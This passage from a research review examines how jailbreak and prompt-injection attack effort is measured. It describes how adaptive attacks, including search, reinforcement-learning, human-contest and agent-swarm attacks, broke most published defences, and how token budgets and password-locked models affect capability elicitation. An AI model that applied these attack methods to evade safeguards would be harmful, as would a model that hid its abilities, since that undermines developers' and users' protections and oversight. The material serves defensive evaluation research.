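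The computation an attack needed also varied by subject within a single model. Ehghaghi and colleagues used the templates on Qwen3-4B-SafeRL, a model with extra safety training, and found that the computation needed to reach 50% differed by up to about fivefold across six categories of harm, with cybercrime and harassment at the extremes. An average over all categories would overstate the computation needed to attack the easiest one, which may be the only one an attacker cares about.

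Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran (2026), in *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models*, also measured attacks in FLOPs. They compared four kinds of attack and fitted a saturating exponential to the results. A simple curve of this type has the form

S(C) = a × (1 − e^(−C/c))

where C is the computation spent, S is the success score, a is the ceiling and c sets how quickly the curve approaches it. The attack reaches 63% of its ceiling when C = c and 95% when C = 3c. Doubling the computation therefore helps a great deal at the start and hardly at all near the ceiling.

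The formula for repeated independent attempts has the same shape, with a ceiling of 100%, if every attempt takes the same effort and every request has the same chance of success. Requests that never succeed lower the ceiling. If one attack's success rate rises quickly to a low ceiling and another's rises slowly to a high one, their curves can cross, so a single number for efficiency may not be enough to tell which attack is stronger.

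Wang and colleagues found that attacks based on rewriting prompts generally used computation more efficiently than those based on mathematical optimisation. They also found that misinformation was usually easier to elicit than other harmful content.

### Conversations and the time to the first jailbreak

Some attackers approach a harmful request gradually over a conversation. They can spend effort on more turns, on retrying a turn that failed or on starting again with a new plan. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested five such attacks on four models with 159 harmful requests, under a generous budget and a limited one. Under the generous budget, each attack kept its original settings and could exchange up to 50 messages with the target. Under the limited budget, it could exchange at most ten messages, could retry each turn at most three times and could not restart.

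| Attack on GPT-5 | ASR with the generous budget | ASR with the limited budget |
|---|---|---|
| CoA | 81.1% | 45.9% |
| FITD | 71.1% | 65.4% |
| XTeaming | 56.6% | 31.8% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% |

CoA lost its lead to FITD, and Crescendo overtook ActorBreaker. ActorBreaker had the largest loss on any model, 35.9 points on Llama-3-70B. CoA, XTeaming and ActorBreaker rely on backtracking or changing plans, so it makes sense that a small budget hurt them most. But Zhang and colleagues changed several limits at once, so the comparison can't show how much of the loss came from fewer messages and how much from the ban on restarts.

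The attacks in the table also used different judges. When Zhang and colleagues counted only successes that three judges agreed on, FITD fell from first place to last on GPT-5 under the limited budget, with an attack success rate of 7.6%. XTeaming came first with 25.2%.

*Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun et al., 2026) measures effort as the number of strategies tried until the first jailbreak. It treats this number as a length of time and applies survival analysis, the statistics that medical researchers use to study how long patients live. The paper tested AI agents, which are models that can use tools such as email or a web browser. An automated attacker tried up to ten strategies on each harmful task, with up to ten turns for each strategy, and stopped at the first success.

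The discovery function Dis(s) gives the share of tasks for which the attacker has found a jailbreak by strategy s. Testers can't calculate an ordinary average time to failure if some tasks never fail, because they don't know how long those tasks would have held out. Survival analysis records them as having lasted at least ten strategies. Talokar and colleagues then summarise the curve by adding up its values:

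RMJD = Dis(1) + Dis(2) + … + Dis(10)

RMJD stands for restricted mean jailbreak discovery, and a higher value means earlier or more frequent jailbreaks. Suppose the attacker eventually succeeds on 60% of tasks against each of two models, so both have a final ASR of 60%. A model's RMJD is 6.0 if all the successes come with the first strategy and 0.6 if they all come with the tenth.

With this method, testers can also estimate the hazard, the chance that the next strategy will work after all the earlier ones have failed. Talokar and colleagues used it to compare attacks in different languages. For one model, Qwen3-Next, the hazard in Telugu was between 0.44 and 0.74 times the hazard in English, so an attacker using Telugu would typically need to try more strategies.

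The ranking of the five target models by resistance to attack stayed consistent as the number of strategies increased, unlike the ranking of the attacks in the two previous comparisons. But one strategy can take from a few turns to ten, so two attacks with the same RMJD may have needed very different numbers of calls. Talokar and colleagues therefore set separate limits on strategies and turns in their formal model.

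### Money, elapsed time and expert hours

Money is the easiest unit to explain to someone outside the field, and a single figure can cover computing, subscriptions and wages. FAR.AI, a non-profit AI safety organisation, has estimated the cost of attacks in dollars. However, a dollar figure depends on the date and the buyer. A student with a free account, a company with a discount and a criminal using stolen access would pay different amounts for the same attack.

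Elapsed time matters when someone has to find or fix a weakness before a deadline, but it depends on the equipment and on how much of the work can run in parallel. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested attacks on 200 requests using one graphics processor. One run of the templates or PAIR took about half an hour to an hour, while one run of GCG took about three to ten hours. More processors could have shortened these times without reducing the total computation.

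Some attacks benefit more from extra machines than others. If every call in the earlier example took two seconds, Attack A would take 200 seconds and Attack B would take 408 if the calls ran one at a time. If A's attempts don't depend on one another, the attacker could send all 100 at once and finish in a few seconds. B would still take several minutes if each helper call built on the previous answer. An attacker short of time would then prefer A, even if B were cheaper.

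None of the automated units includes the work of inventing an attack. In He and colleagues' tests, CodeAttack, a set of eight fixed templates, averaged 90.7% across the five models with at most eight target calls per request and no helper. It beat Best-of-N and all but one of the helper-based attacks, even though those attacks could make up to 100 target calls. But somebody had to write the templates, and He and colleagues acknowledge that counting target calls leaves out this labour. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of published jailbreaks, found that most still rely heavily on strategies devised by people.

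Expert hours, which the AI Security Institute reports for some of its tests, do include this work. They are most useful for estimating the effort needed to find a new jailbreak. Once someone publishes the jailbreak, others can copy it in minutes, so the inventor's hours are a poor guide to how much effort the next attacker needs.

### One scale or several?

Ehghaghi and colleagues want a single scale so they can compare templates, helper models and mathematical searches directly. The number of operations stays the same whatever hardware runs them. They also borrow the work factor from traditional computer security, which is the computational effort needed to break a system. A defence can be valuable if it makes an attack require too much computation to be worthwhile, even if the attack would eventually succeed.

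He and colleagues object that computation, target access and helper calls are not interchangeable. An attacker with plenty of processors can still run out of allowed queries, and two attacks with equal FLOPs may carry very different risks of detection. They also point out that developers of closed models generally don't disclose how much computation an answer takes. Outsiders would have to estimate the target's share of the total, and a wrong guess about the model's size could change which attack appears to use less computation.

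Ehghaghi and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They argue that FLOPs convert into money, energy or time by a factor that depends on the hardware or contract, so a ranking by FLOPs should carry over to those units. It does if the same factor applies to the whole attack, but it may not if the attacker pays a provider's price for the target and runs the helper on a cheap machine at home, because an operation on the target then costs more than one on the helper. This is why the order of A and B changed when the helper's price fell.

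Computation is a sensible common scale for comparing attacks on open models that the attacker runs on their own machines, as long as the attacks involve little human labour or similar amounts of it. For closed models, separate counts of calls to the target model and to helper models are more informative, because readers can apply their own prices and limits. With a single total, they can't work out how much of each resource the attack used.

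Separate counts often don't identify a single best attack. He and colleagues look for attacks that no other attack beats on one count without doing worse on the other. Six attacks reached a 60% success rate on Llama-3.1-8B, and four of them met this condition at that rate. To choose among the four, a reader has to decide how many helper calls one target call is worth, which depends on how many accounts the attacker has.

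## What happens to published defences when the attack is strengthened?

Researchers who invent a defence are usually the first to test it, so the first published attack success rate (ASR) depends on how hard they tried to break their own work. Several teams have since attacked published defences with more effort, first for image classifiers and later for language models, and most of the defences failed.

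### Image classifiers, 2017 to 2020

An image classifier labels what a picture shows. An adversarial example is a picture that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the classifier gets the label wrong.

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten methods for detecting adversarial examples and evaded all ten. Six were much less effective than believed even against an attack that ignored the detector but was stronger than those in the original tests. When Carlini and Wagner tailored the attack to each detector, five added no protection, three added a little, and two helped only on simple pictures. The original tests had mostly used weak attacks or left out attackers who knew about the detector. Some had used only handwritten digits, which are easier to protect than colour photographs.

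One of the ten detectors ran the classifier many times with random parts switched off and raised an alarm if the answers varied. On handwritten digits, it caught 96% of adversarial examples from older attacks and 75% from a stronger one. Carlini and Wagner then tailored an attack to it, and it still caught 60%. If they had stopped there, they could have reported that the detector largely withstood an adaptive attack. But they worked out why the attack had failed and built a second one, which succeeded 98% of the time. To evade the detector, attacks had to alter colour photographs about five times as much as before, but people still couldn't see the changes.

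A year later, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at a leading conference. Many attacks on classifiers follow the gradient, a calculation of which small changes to the picture would most increase the classifier's error. Seven of the nine defences made the gradient useless, so the usual attacks failed even though adversarial examples still existed. Athalye and colleagues worked around this and broke six of the seven completely and one partly. The inventors of one defence had reported 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack and dismissed a broader attack as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues ran a broader attack that reduced accuracy to zero.

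The other two defences, which both trained the classifier on adversarial examples, held up. One had a claimed accuracy of only about 16% under attack, because it had already been tested properly.

By 2020, nearly all new defences came with an adaptive test, compared with a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) chose thirteen defences from leading conferences and broke them all. Many inventors had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. The successful attacks were simpler than the inventors' and used well-known tools, so the inventors already had the necessary techniques available. No single strategy worked on all thirteen defences, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated.

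### Eight defences for AI agents

Strong tests are harder to run on language models than on image classifiers. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, point out that attackers of image classifiers usually had to keep their changes within a fixed limit, that anyone could check whether the label was wrong, and that programs found better attacks than people did. With a language model, the attacker can write anything, success is often a matter of judgement, and at the time people still found better attacks than programs. Many developers of language-model defences nevertheless went back to testing them against fixed lists of known attacks, or ran a general-purpose attack program with little computation. Nasr and colleagues consider this worse than how image-classifier defences were tested ten years earlier.

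Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, re-tested eight defences against prompt injection. They built two agents on small open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama3-8B, and gave the attacker full access to the agent and the defence. On 100 test cases, the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 50% of the time against every defence they tried on either agent. One defence, a detector trained to spot injections, flagged 61% of the original attacks on each agent, but only 1% of the adaptive attacks on the Vicuna agent and 10% of those on the Llama agent.

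On the Llama agent, the original attacks had succeeded only 9% of the time with no defence. The new attacks succeeded more than 50% of the time with a defence in place, so they were far stronger in general, as well as better fitted to the defences. The main comparison has no figure for the new attacks on an undefended agent, so it can't show whether the defences still helped a little. The results also come from small models whose inner workings the attacker could see, unlike those of closed commercial models.

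### Twelve defences and four ways of attacking

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues released a larger study, which they later published at USENIX Security 2026, a leading security conference. It covered jailbreaks as well as prompt injections, and used four families of attack:

- Gradient-based attacks use the model's internal calculations to choose changes to the text.
- Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model by trial and error on the target's responses.
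- In a search-based attack, a language model keeps proposing new versions of the most promising attempts so far.
- In human attacks, people write the attempts themselves. More than 500 people entered an online contest with $20,000 in prizes.

For each of the twelve defences, Nasr and colleagues picked the automated attack they thought most likely to work. They also tested most of the prompt-injection defences in the human contest.

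| Kind of defence | How it works | ASR under the automated attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Extra instructions or markings show the model which text to follow | Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching above 95%, RPO 98% |
| Training | The developer trains the model on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers and StruQ 100%, MetaSecAlign 96% |
| Filtering | A separate model screens the text for attacks | Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor 90% or more, PIGuard 71% |
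| Secret knowledge | A hidden check shows whether the text has taken control of the model | MELON 95%, Data Sentinel bypassed in every case |

The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences. The two prompting defences against injection were Spotlighting, which marks the trusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Their attack success rate was as low as 1% under the fixed attacks of AgentDojo, a public test for agents, but above 95% for both under the search-based attack. People in the contest found 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching.

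The gap isn't always this large. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the strongest fixed attack with the strongest adaptive attack on each of several defences. On the small model Qwen3-4B, the average attack success rate rose from 21.7% with the fixed attacks to 41.8% with the adaptive ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was 11.5 points.

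### Computation, tailoring or human skill?

Nasr and colleagues strengthened the attacks in several ways at once. The fixed attack on AgentDojo was one ready-made template, while the search could query the target up to 800 times per scenario, learned from each failure, and received feedback from the defence. They didn't test 800 independent attempts, so the study can't show how much of the increase came from trying more often and how much from adapting.

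More computation alone would probably not have changed the search results much, since most searches levelled off after 100 to 200 queries. Nasr and colleagues think several separate searches per scenario would have done better than one longer search, because the results varied a lot from run to run.

The effect of knowing the defence is clearer for MELON, which does a second run with a different request to check whether the untrusted text is controlling the model's actions. MELON relies on the attacker not knowing about the second run. On Llama-3.3-70B, the search succeeded 76% of the time without details of how MELON works and 95% of the time with full details, so most of its success didn't depend on those details.

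The human contest's headline result is better evidence for the value of many different attackers than for the skill of a typical one. On 29 scenarios that both people and the search attempted, at least one person succeeded on every scenario, while the search succeeded on 69%. But up to several hundred people attempted each scenario, compared with a single search. Only three people tried all 29. The best of them succeeded on 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. The participants didn't know whether a defence was in place, so they succeeded without tailoring their attacks to a known design.

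*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), a benchmark presented at the machine learning conference ICML, separated the effect of adapting an attack from that of repeating it. A language model had up to 15 rounds to make another model break a rule, for instance by revealing a password. The attacker remembered earlier rounds, while the target started afresh each time. Three models served as both attackers and targets in 21 scenarios, for a total of 945 contests.

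| Target | ASR counting only the first round | ASR after up to 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

The conference abstract by Jain and colleagues gives a slightly higher range after 15 rounds, 8.3% to 19.0%. The success rate was still rising when the contests ended, so these figures depend on when the researchers stopped.

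Repetition could explain much of the rise for Gemini, since 15 independent attempts with a 1% chance each would succeed at least once about 14% of the time. Jain and colleagues therefore ran a control on three scenarios, giving each attacker 15 attempts per contest. An attacker that could see its earlier attempts and the target's answers won 13 of 36 contests, while one without that history won none of 36. In these scenarios, at least, the attacker succeeded by learning from its failures.

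In another small experiment, the attack success rate fell from 57.4% to 31.5% when the target could also remember earlier rounds. A benchmark that always starts a new session will therefore overstate the success of an attacker who has to stay in one conversation. It will understate success if it never starts a new session but the attacker can.

Effort also includes the attacker's ability, which can matter more than the number of attempts. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) had 16 copies of an attacking model work together and share notes. They varied the attacking model and kept the set-up the same. The targets were Google's own Gemini models, with the protections outside the model switched off.

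| Attacking model and query limit | ASR on Gemini 3.7 Flash | ASR on Gemini 3.8 Flash | ASR on Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, 150 queries | 21% | 24% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, 150 queries | 18% | 23% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, 150 queries | 30% | 27% | 0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, 150 queries | 69% | 66% | 13% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, 320 queries | 94% | 90% | 34% |

None of the three weaker attackers succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon in any of the 100 scenarios. The strongest attacker succeeded in 13 with the same number of queries and in 34 with about twice as many.

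The strongest attacker also did better when it could reuse strategies that had worked in earlier scenarios instead of starting each scenario with none. Its success rate against Gemini 3.8 Flash rose from 65% to 95%, still with 150 queries.

These rates don't directly measure the danger to Gemini users, because the attacker was only trying to make the model take a harmless, unrelated action, such as logging someone's blood pressure during a request to book a tutor. A model might follow that instruction but refuse a harmful one, such as emptying a bank account. In a separate test with all the product's protections switched on, an attacker based on another model succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios within 25 queries. A publicly available adaptive attack had succeeded in 2 of the 80.

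### Does the freedom to choose the attack weaken the result?

A sceptic could object that Nasr and colleagues used the kind of freedom that caused trouble in psychology, because they chose which defences to test and which attack to use on each. They also used the test from each defence's original paper so, as they say, the success rates can't be used to rank the defences. Attacks succeeded 100% of the time against Circuit Breakers and 71% against PIGuard, but both the attacks and the tests were different, and either could explain the gap.

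This objection doesn't undermine the finding that each defence can be broken, because one working attack within the threat model refutes a claim of robustness, however the researchers chose it. Real attackers would also choose the most promising attack. If an attack works on most of 80 scenarios and people have checked the successes, chance is an unlikely explanation.

Successful attacks don't always work again, though. When Jain and colleagues replayed the messages from 62 successful contests, the messages worked in 67% of trials against the same target, but in only 12% against the other two targets. This helps to explain why fixed lists of old attacks are a weak test, since most attacks on such a list first worked on some other model.

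The researchers chose which defences to attack, which limits what anyone can conclude about defences in general. All twelve defences in the study by Nasr and colleagues failed, but they weren't a random sample, so the result can't be used to estimate how many published defences would fail. Nasr and colleagues left out "plan-then-execute" defences such as CaMeL, in which the agent fixes its plan before it reads any untrusted text. In most of their scenarios, an injection was certain to fail against such a defence. Tramèr and colleagues also chose their thirteen defences by hand, looking for a variety of ideas, but they chose them before they knew the results and reported every case.

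A high ASR also doesn't prove that a defence is useless. Proving that requires running the same attack on the same model without the defence, which Nasr and colleagues did for the AgentDojo tests. In the table below, the fixed attack always uses the same template and the search always uses the same method, so the rates within each column are more comparable than the headline rates. They cover the same 80 scenarios, except that the search results for Protect AI exclude the attacker goals that this filter made impossible to achieve.

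| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |
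| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence, so anyone who used it to test a defence on that model would have reported a perfect score even if the defence did nothing. The search also did noticeably worse on GPT-5 Mini than on Gemini, a difference omitted from the summary "above 90% for most". Nasr and colleagues expect that more attempts would close the gap, but they didn't test this.

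The 1% for Spotlighting also depended on the model it was tested on. That model was MetaSecAlign, a version of Llama that its developers had already trained to resist injections, and it scored 5% under the fixed attack without Spotlighting. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting already looked weak under the fixed attack, at 28%.

PIGuard did lower the success rate, by 26 to 39 points across the four models. The typical successful search against Gemini took 46 queries instead of 13. But Gemini completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks with PIGuard, compared with 74% without it, so part of the protection may come from blocking harmless text. For the four filters, the search also received the filter's verdict and confidence score after each attempt. An outside attacker might not see these and could need more attempts.

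Few developers have disputed the results of such re-tests. Tramèr and colleagues contacted the developers of all thirteen defences. Twelve teams acknowledged that the attacks worked, and one didn't reply. The developers of two methods examined by Athalye and colleagues qualified their claims. One team said it had never meant its detector as a defence, and another's defence may be stronger against an attacker who doesn't know exactly how it processes the image. Both points concern the threat model and don't challenge the attacks.

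### Defences that held in 2026

Several defences from 2026 have survived an adaptive test, but the tests differ greatly in strength. *MINE* (2026) presents a defence that removes suspicious passages from a document before a model answers questions about it, and tests it against an attack designed with full knowledge of its method and settings. It was the only usable defence in the paper's comparison. Two rival defences let through 61% and 80% of the attacks on one set of documents, and two others blocked attacks mainly by ignoring the document, so the model could no longer answer the questions. However, the adaptive test used a single attack from the same paper as the defence, and most of the thirteen image defences had also passed that kind of test.

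*RAISED* (2026), which introduces a training method for agents, is more cautious and claims robustness only to static attacks. It also describes tests with a published program that adapts its injections to the target. Against most of the models and defences tested, the program never had a success to learn from. The paper says that a failed search is not evidence of robustness, and it leaves the runs out of its results rather than reporting a success rate near zero.

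An extra paragraph of instructions can give partial protection. Jain and colleagues used one to tell the targets to trust the original task over later additions that contradicted it. Across six scenarios, the adaptive attacker's success rate fell from 40.7% to 25.9%. It fell to zero in two scenarios where the attacker relied on false claims of authority, with 45 contests in each. It didn't change in the scenario about revealing a password.

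The strongest results come from defences that don't rely on the model's judgement. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attacker that revised its strategies over hundreds of rounds to make a model reveal secrets. The attacker eventually broke every defence that depended on the model protecting itself. The only defence that held was ordinary program code that checked each answer before the user saw it, and it let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. This approach suits a known secret because a program can search for it. A check for dangerous advice would be much harder to write, since such advice can take any form.

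*Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) combines a mathematical guarantee that untrusted text can never authorise an action with an ordinary defence that tries to stop injected instructions from affecting the model's answers. No adaptive attacker bypassed the guarantee, including one with full inside knowledge, as expected if the proof is correct. The ordinary defence blocked 94% of static attacks and did modestly worse against adaptive ones.

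CaMeL and similar systems restrict what an agent can do, whatever the model decides. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) sets out a test for them in which the attacker knows the rules and also tries to fake the origin of a text or talk the user into approving an action. In June 2026, the paper still described it as unknown whether such systems would withstand a strong attack of this kind. These defences also make agents less useful, because an agent that must fix its plan in advance can't do tasks in which the next step depends on what it reads.

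## How much does elicitation effort change what a model appears able to do?

A model may score zero on a capability test because it lacks the ability, but it may also score zero because it ran out of tokens, lost track of what it did an hour earlier or didn't have a tool it needed.

### Forms of elicitation

Testers can improve a model's performance by writing a better prompt or giving the model tools. A model with tools needs software, called a scaffold or harness, that runs the model's commands, returns the results and controls how much of the earlier transcript the model sees at each step.

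Fine-tuning changes the model itself by training it a little further on examples of the task. Testers need either access to the model's weights or a developer willing to do the training.

Testers can also let the model work for longer. A model can only take in a limited amount of text at once, so long runs need a way to handle older material. One method is compaction, in which the model replaces the earlier part of the record with a summary. Finally, testers can accept more than one answer per task, with or without telling the model whether each answer was right.

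Davidson and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, found that most of the techniques they surveyed improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training computation would, and some more than a twentyfold increase would. This is broadly in line with the AI Security Institute's estimate.

Greenblatt and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, tested whether fine-tuning could recover abilities they had deliberately hidden. Their models performed well only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise imitated a weaker model. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations of the task was often enough to bring the ability back without the password. Fine-tuning was less reliable without good demonstrations, which testers might not have if a model could do something no human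 expert can.

### Larger token budgets on seven benchmarks

Agents can now work on a single task for hours, so the length of the run has become a large part of elicitation. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured its effect at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). They ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks:

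- TerminalBench sets jobs at a command line.
- SWE-Bench Pro requires changes to real software projects.
- FrontierMath contains advanced mathematics problems.
- Humanity's Last Exam contains expert questions from many fields.
- HealthBench grades answers in medical conversations against lists of points written by doctors.

They also reused AISI's results from two cybersecurity benchmarks, which included some different models and brought the total to 12 models. Each model had five runs per task on the cybersecurity benchmarks. On the other five benchmarks, each model had five runs with feedback on whether its answers were correct and five without.

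McFadyen and colleagues gave their main runs budgets of 5 to 30 million tokens, which they describe as one to three orders of magnitude above the usual defaults. Every model used the same simple scaffold, with compaction and no fine-tuning. They did not tailor the set-up to any particular benchmark, so the scores are a lower bound on what the models could do.

The results are budget curves, which plot score against tokens spent. Each run counts as zero until it first reaches its best score, and as that score from then on. The average over all runs at a given token budget is therefore roughly what testers would have reported if they had stopped every run there.

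| Benchmark | Typical published budget (tokens) | Budget in the study (tokens) | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench | 0.9 to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 0.5 to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

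Where the published budgets vary, the table gives the gain measured from the largest one. The size of the gain depends heavily on the starting point. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of this research for a wider audience, reports a rise of about 25% on the two software benchmarks because it starts from 1 million tokens. A test at that budget would have missed a good deal of what the model could do, but one at the largest published budget would have missed almost nothing.

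The two large gains, on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, are also uncertain. On both, the reported spread around the average gain was almost as large as the gain itself. The study used only 12 FrontierMath problems, each worth 8.3 points, so the average gain there was about one and a half problems.

Some of the curves were still rising when the budget ran out, including those of all six models on TerminalBench and all ten on the set of short cybersecurity tasks. However, McFadyen and colleagues set a low threshold for "still rising" of one point per tenfold increase in tokens, or about 0.3 points for the last doubling. With 71 cybersecurity tasks and five runs of each, two late successes among 355 runs would be enough to meet it.

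HealthBench is the clearest evidence that a bigger budget doesn't always reveal more. All six models levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens, although they had about 600 times as many available. The models may have lacked the medical knowledge, but McFadyen and colleagues also consider it possible that the judge couldn't recognise better answers or that the scaffold didn't suit the task.

AISI suggests that extra computation helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit (a way to take advantage of a software flaw). The results on Humanity's Last Exam fit this explanation less well, because models gained almost 12 points there without tools. Results on a test of whether a model can give sound advice on dangerous laboratory work might resemble those on HealthBench or those on Humanity's Last Exam, but none of the seven benchmarks measures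 this ability directly.

Other studies often don't report the limits placed on a model. McFadyen and colleagues reviewed 61 published sources for these five benchmarks, including developers' reports and public leaderboards. Of these sources, 69% gave no token limit and 46% didn't specify how many answers the model could submit.

### Repeated submissions and feedback

McFadyen and colleagues let a model submit up to 999 answers in one run. In half the runs, the model was told after each submission whether its answer was correct or, on HealthBench, its score. In the other half, it was told only that its answer had been saved. A separate language model ended the run if three answers in a row meant the same thing.

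Allowing more submissions after the first answer raised scores by between 6.4 points (FrontierMath) and 17.3 points (Humanity's Last Exam). Feedback made the most difference on Humanity's Last Exam, where resubmission added 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without it. McFadyen and colleagues had already removed the multiple-choice questions because a model could have guessed the answers.

A score obtained with this feedback can overstate what the model would achieve in real use. Someone who asks a hard factual question usually doesn't know the answer, so they can't tell the model to try again until it gets it right. McFadyen and colleagues consider the feedback most realistic where an outside check already exists, as with running code or a formal proof. Hackers often have such a check, since they can see whether an exploit got them into the system. But a person following instructions for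 making a toxin might not find out whether they work until after weeks of effort.

The runs without feedback have some of this problem too, because a run received credit for its best answer even if the model later replaced it with a worse one. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last answer, scores fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models reached a good answer and then moved away from it. Scores on SWE-Bench Pro didn't fall, because the models kept a correct solution once they had one. In a small pilot, having another language model choose among the answers recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks.

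The same number of tokens can also be used for one long run or several short ones. On Humanity's Last Exam, ten short runs solved 60.6% of the questions at least once, compared with 41.7% for one long run. On HealthBench, where a score of about 0.38 or more counted as a success, the figures were 78.4% and 50.1%. HealthBench scores therefore levelled off as a single run got longer, but not as the number of runs grew. To benefit from the extra runs, a user would have to recognise the best of ten medical answers.

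Short runs helped less on tasks that take many steps. Splitting the token budget into ten short runs added less than three points on SWE-Bench Pro and FrontierMath, and it helped on SWE-Bench Pro only once the total reached at least 23 million tokens. Three of the newer models did worse on FrontierMath with ten short runs than with one long one. A tester who repeats a short run many times may therefore miss an ability that appears only when the model has time to finish.

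### Why a fixed cap cuts off the longest tasks first

The strongest evidence that typical token budgets are too small comes from cybersecurity. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported that recent models made good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than those typical in the field. AISI ran the tests with Irregular, a company that evaluates the hacking abilities of AI models. Models needed more than 10 million tokens, but no more than 50 million, to solve about 8% of AISI's tasks, or roughly six of 71.

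The success rate rose by about the same amount each time the token budget doubled. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. The budget doubles about 4.6 times over that range, and each doubling adds a little over five points, so the next five points would take another 50 million tokens per attempt. An average run at the 50-million limit cost about $10, so five runs on each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550 per model. A government institute can afford that, but the expense adds up over many models and repeated tests. AISI warns that it had too few runs to estimate the success rates precisely.

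The late successes tend to come on long tasks. For 211 software tasks and 78 cybersecurity tasks, AISI compared the time a skilled person would need with the number of tokens in the cheapest successful run by any model. The two rose together along a power law:

tokens needed ∝ (human time)ᵇ, with b between about 0.7 and 1.0

A task that takes a person ten times as long needs about five to ten times as many tokens. This estimate is based on the successful runs that used the fewest tokens, so wasted tokens are unlikely to explain the whole pattern. However, the data vary widely around the trend and include only tasks that some model solved.

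Suppose models need 1 million tokens for each hour a task would take a person. Under a cap of 2.5 million tokens, no model can finish a task longer than two and a half hours. The cap doesn't affect the result for an older model that can manage two-hour tasks, but a newer model that can manage twenty-hour tasks appears limited to two and a half. The newer model can handle tasks ten times as long, but the evaluation shows only a 25% improvement. A cap of 50 million tokens would show the whole difference.

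AISI's estimates of models' time horizons, and of how fast those horizons are growing, were both higher when models had a larger token budget. The time horizon here is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model completes 80% of the time. When AISI raised the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the estimate for one recent model rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours, and the estimate for the most advanced models rose from roughly 2 hours to 14. For models released over the past year, the trend at the frontier was about 60% steeper with the larger budget, which would shorten a doubling time of four months to two and a half.

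The 14-hour figure is less certain than the direction of the change, because the longest task in the suite takes 12 hours and only six tasks take eight hours or more, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. AISI also warns that without the cap of 2.5 million tokens, success rates are so high that horizons become impossible to calculate. It therefore keeps the cap for its main trend, knowing that this understates ability, so that it can measure the models and compare them over time.

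Among the newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks on every attempt within the 2.5-million-token cap. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 always completed five of them within the cap, and it always completed the sixth once AISI removed the cap. A budget that was too small for one generation of models may therefore be enough for the next. These results also seem inconsistent with an estimated frontier time horizon of only about two hours at that budget. One possible reason is that the estimate draws on tasks of every length, so failures on shorter ones can lower it.

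Newer models don't improve on every measure or every task. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models solved more tasks on all six benchmarks where the comparison was possible, but used significantly fewer tokens per solution on only four. AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of individual tasks, depending on the suite.

### A simulated attack on a company network

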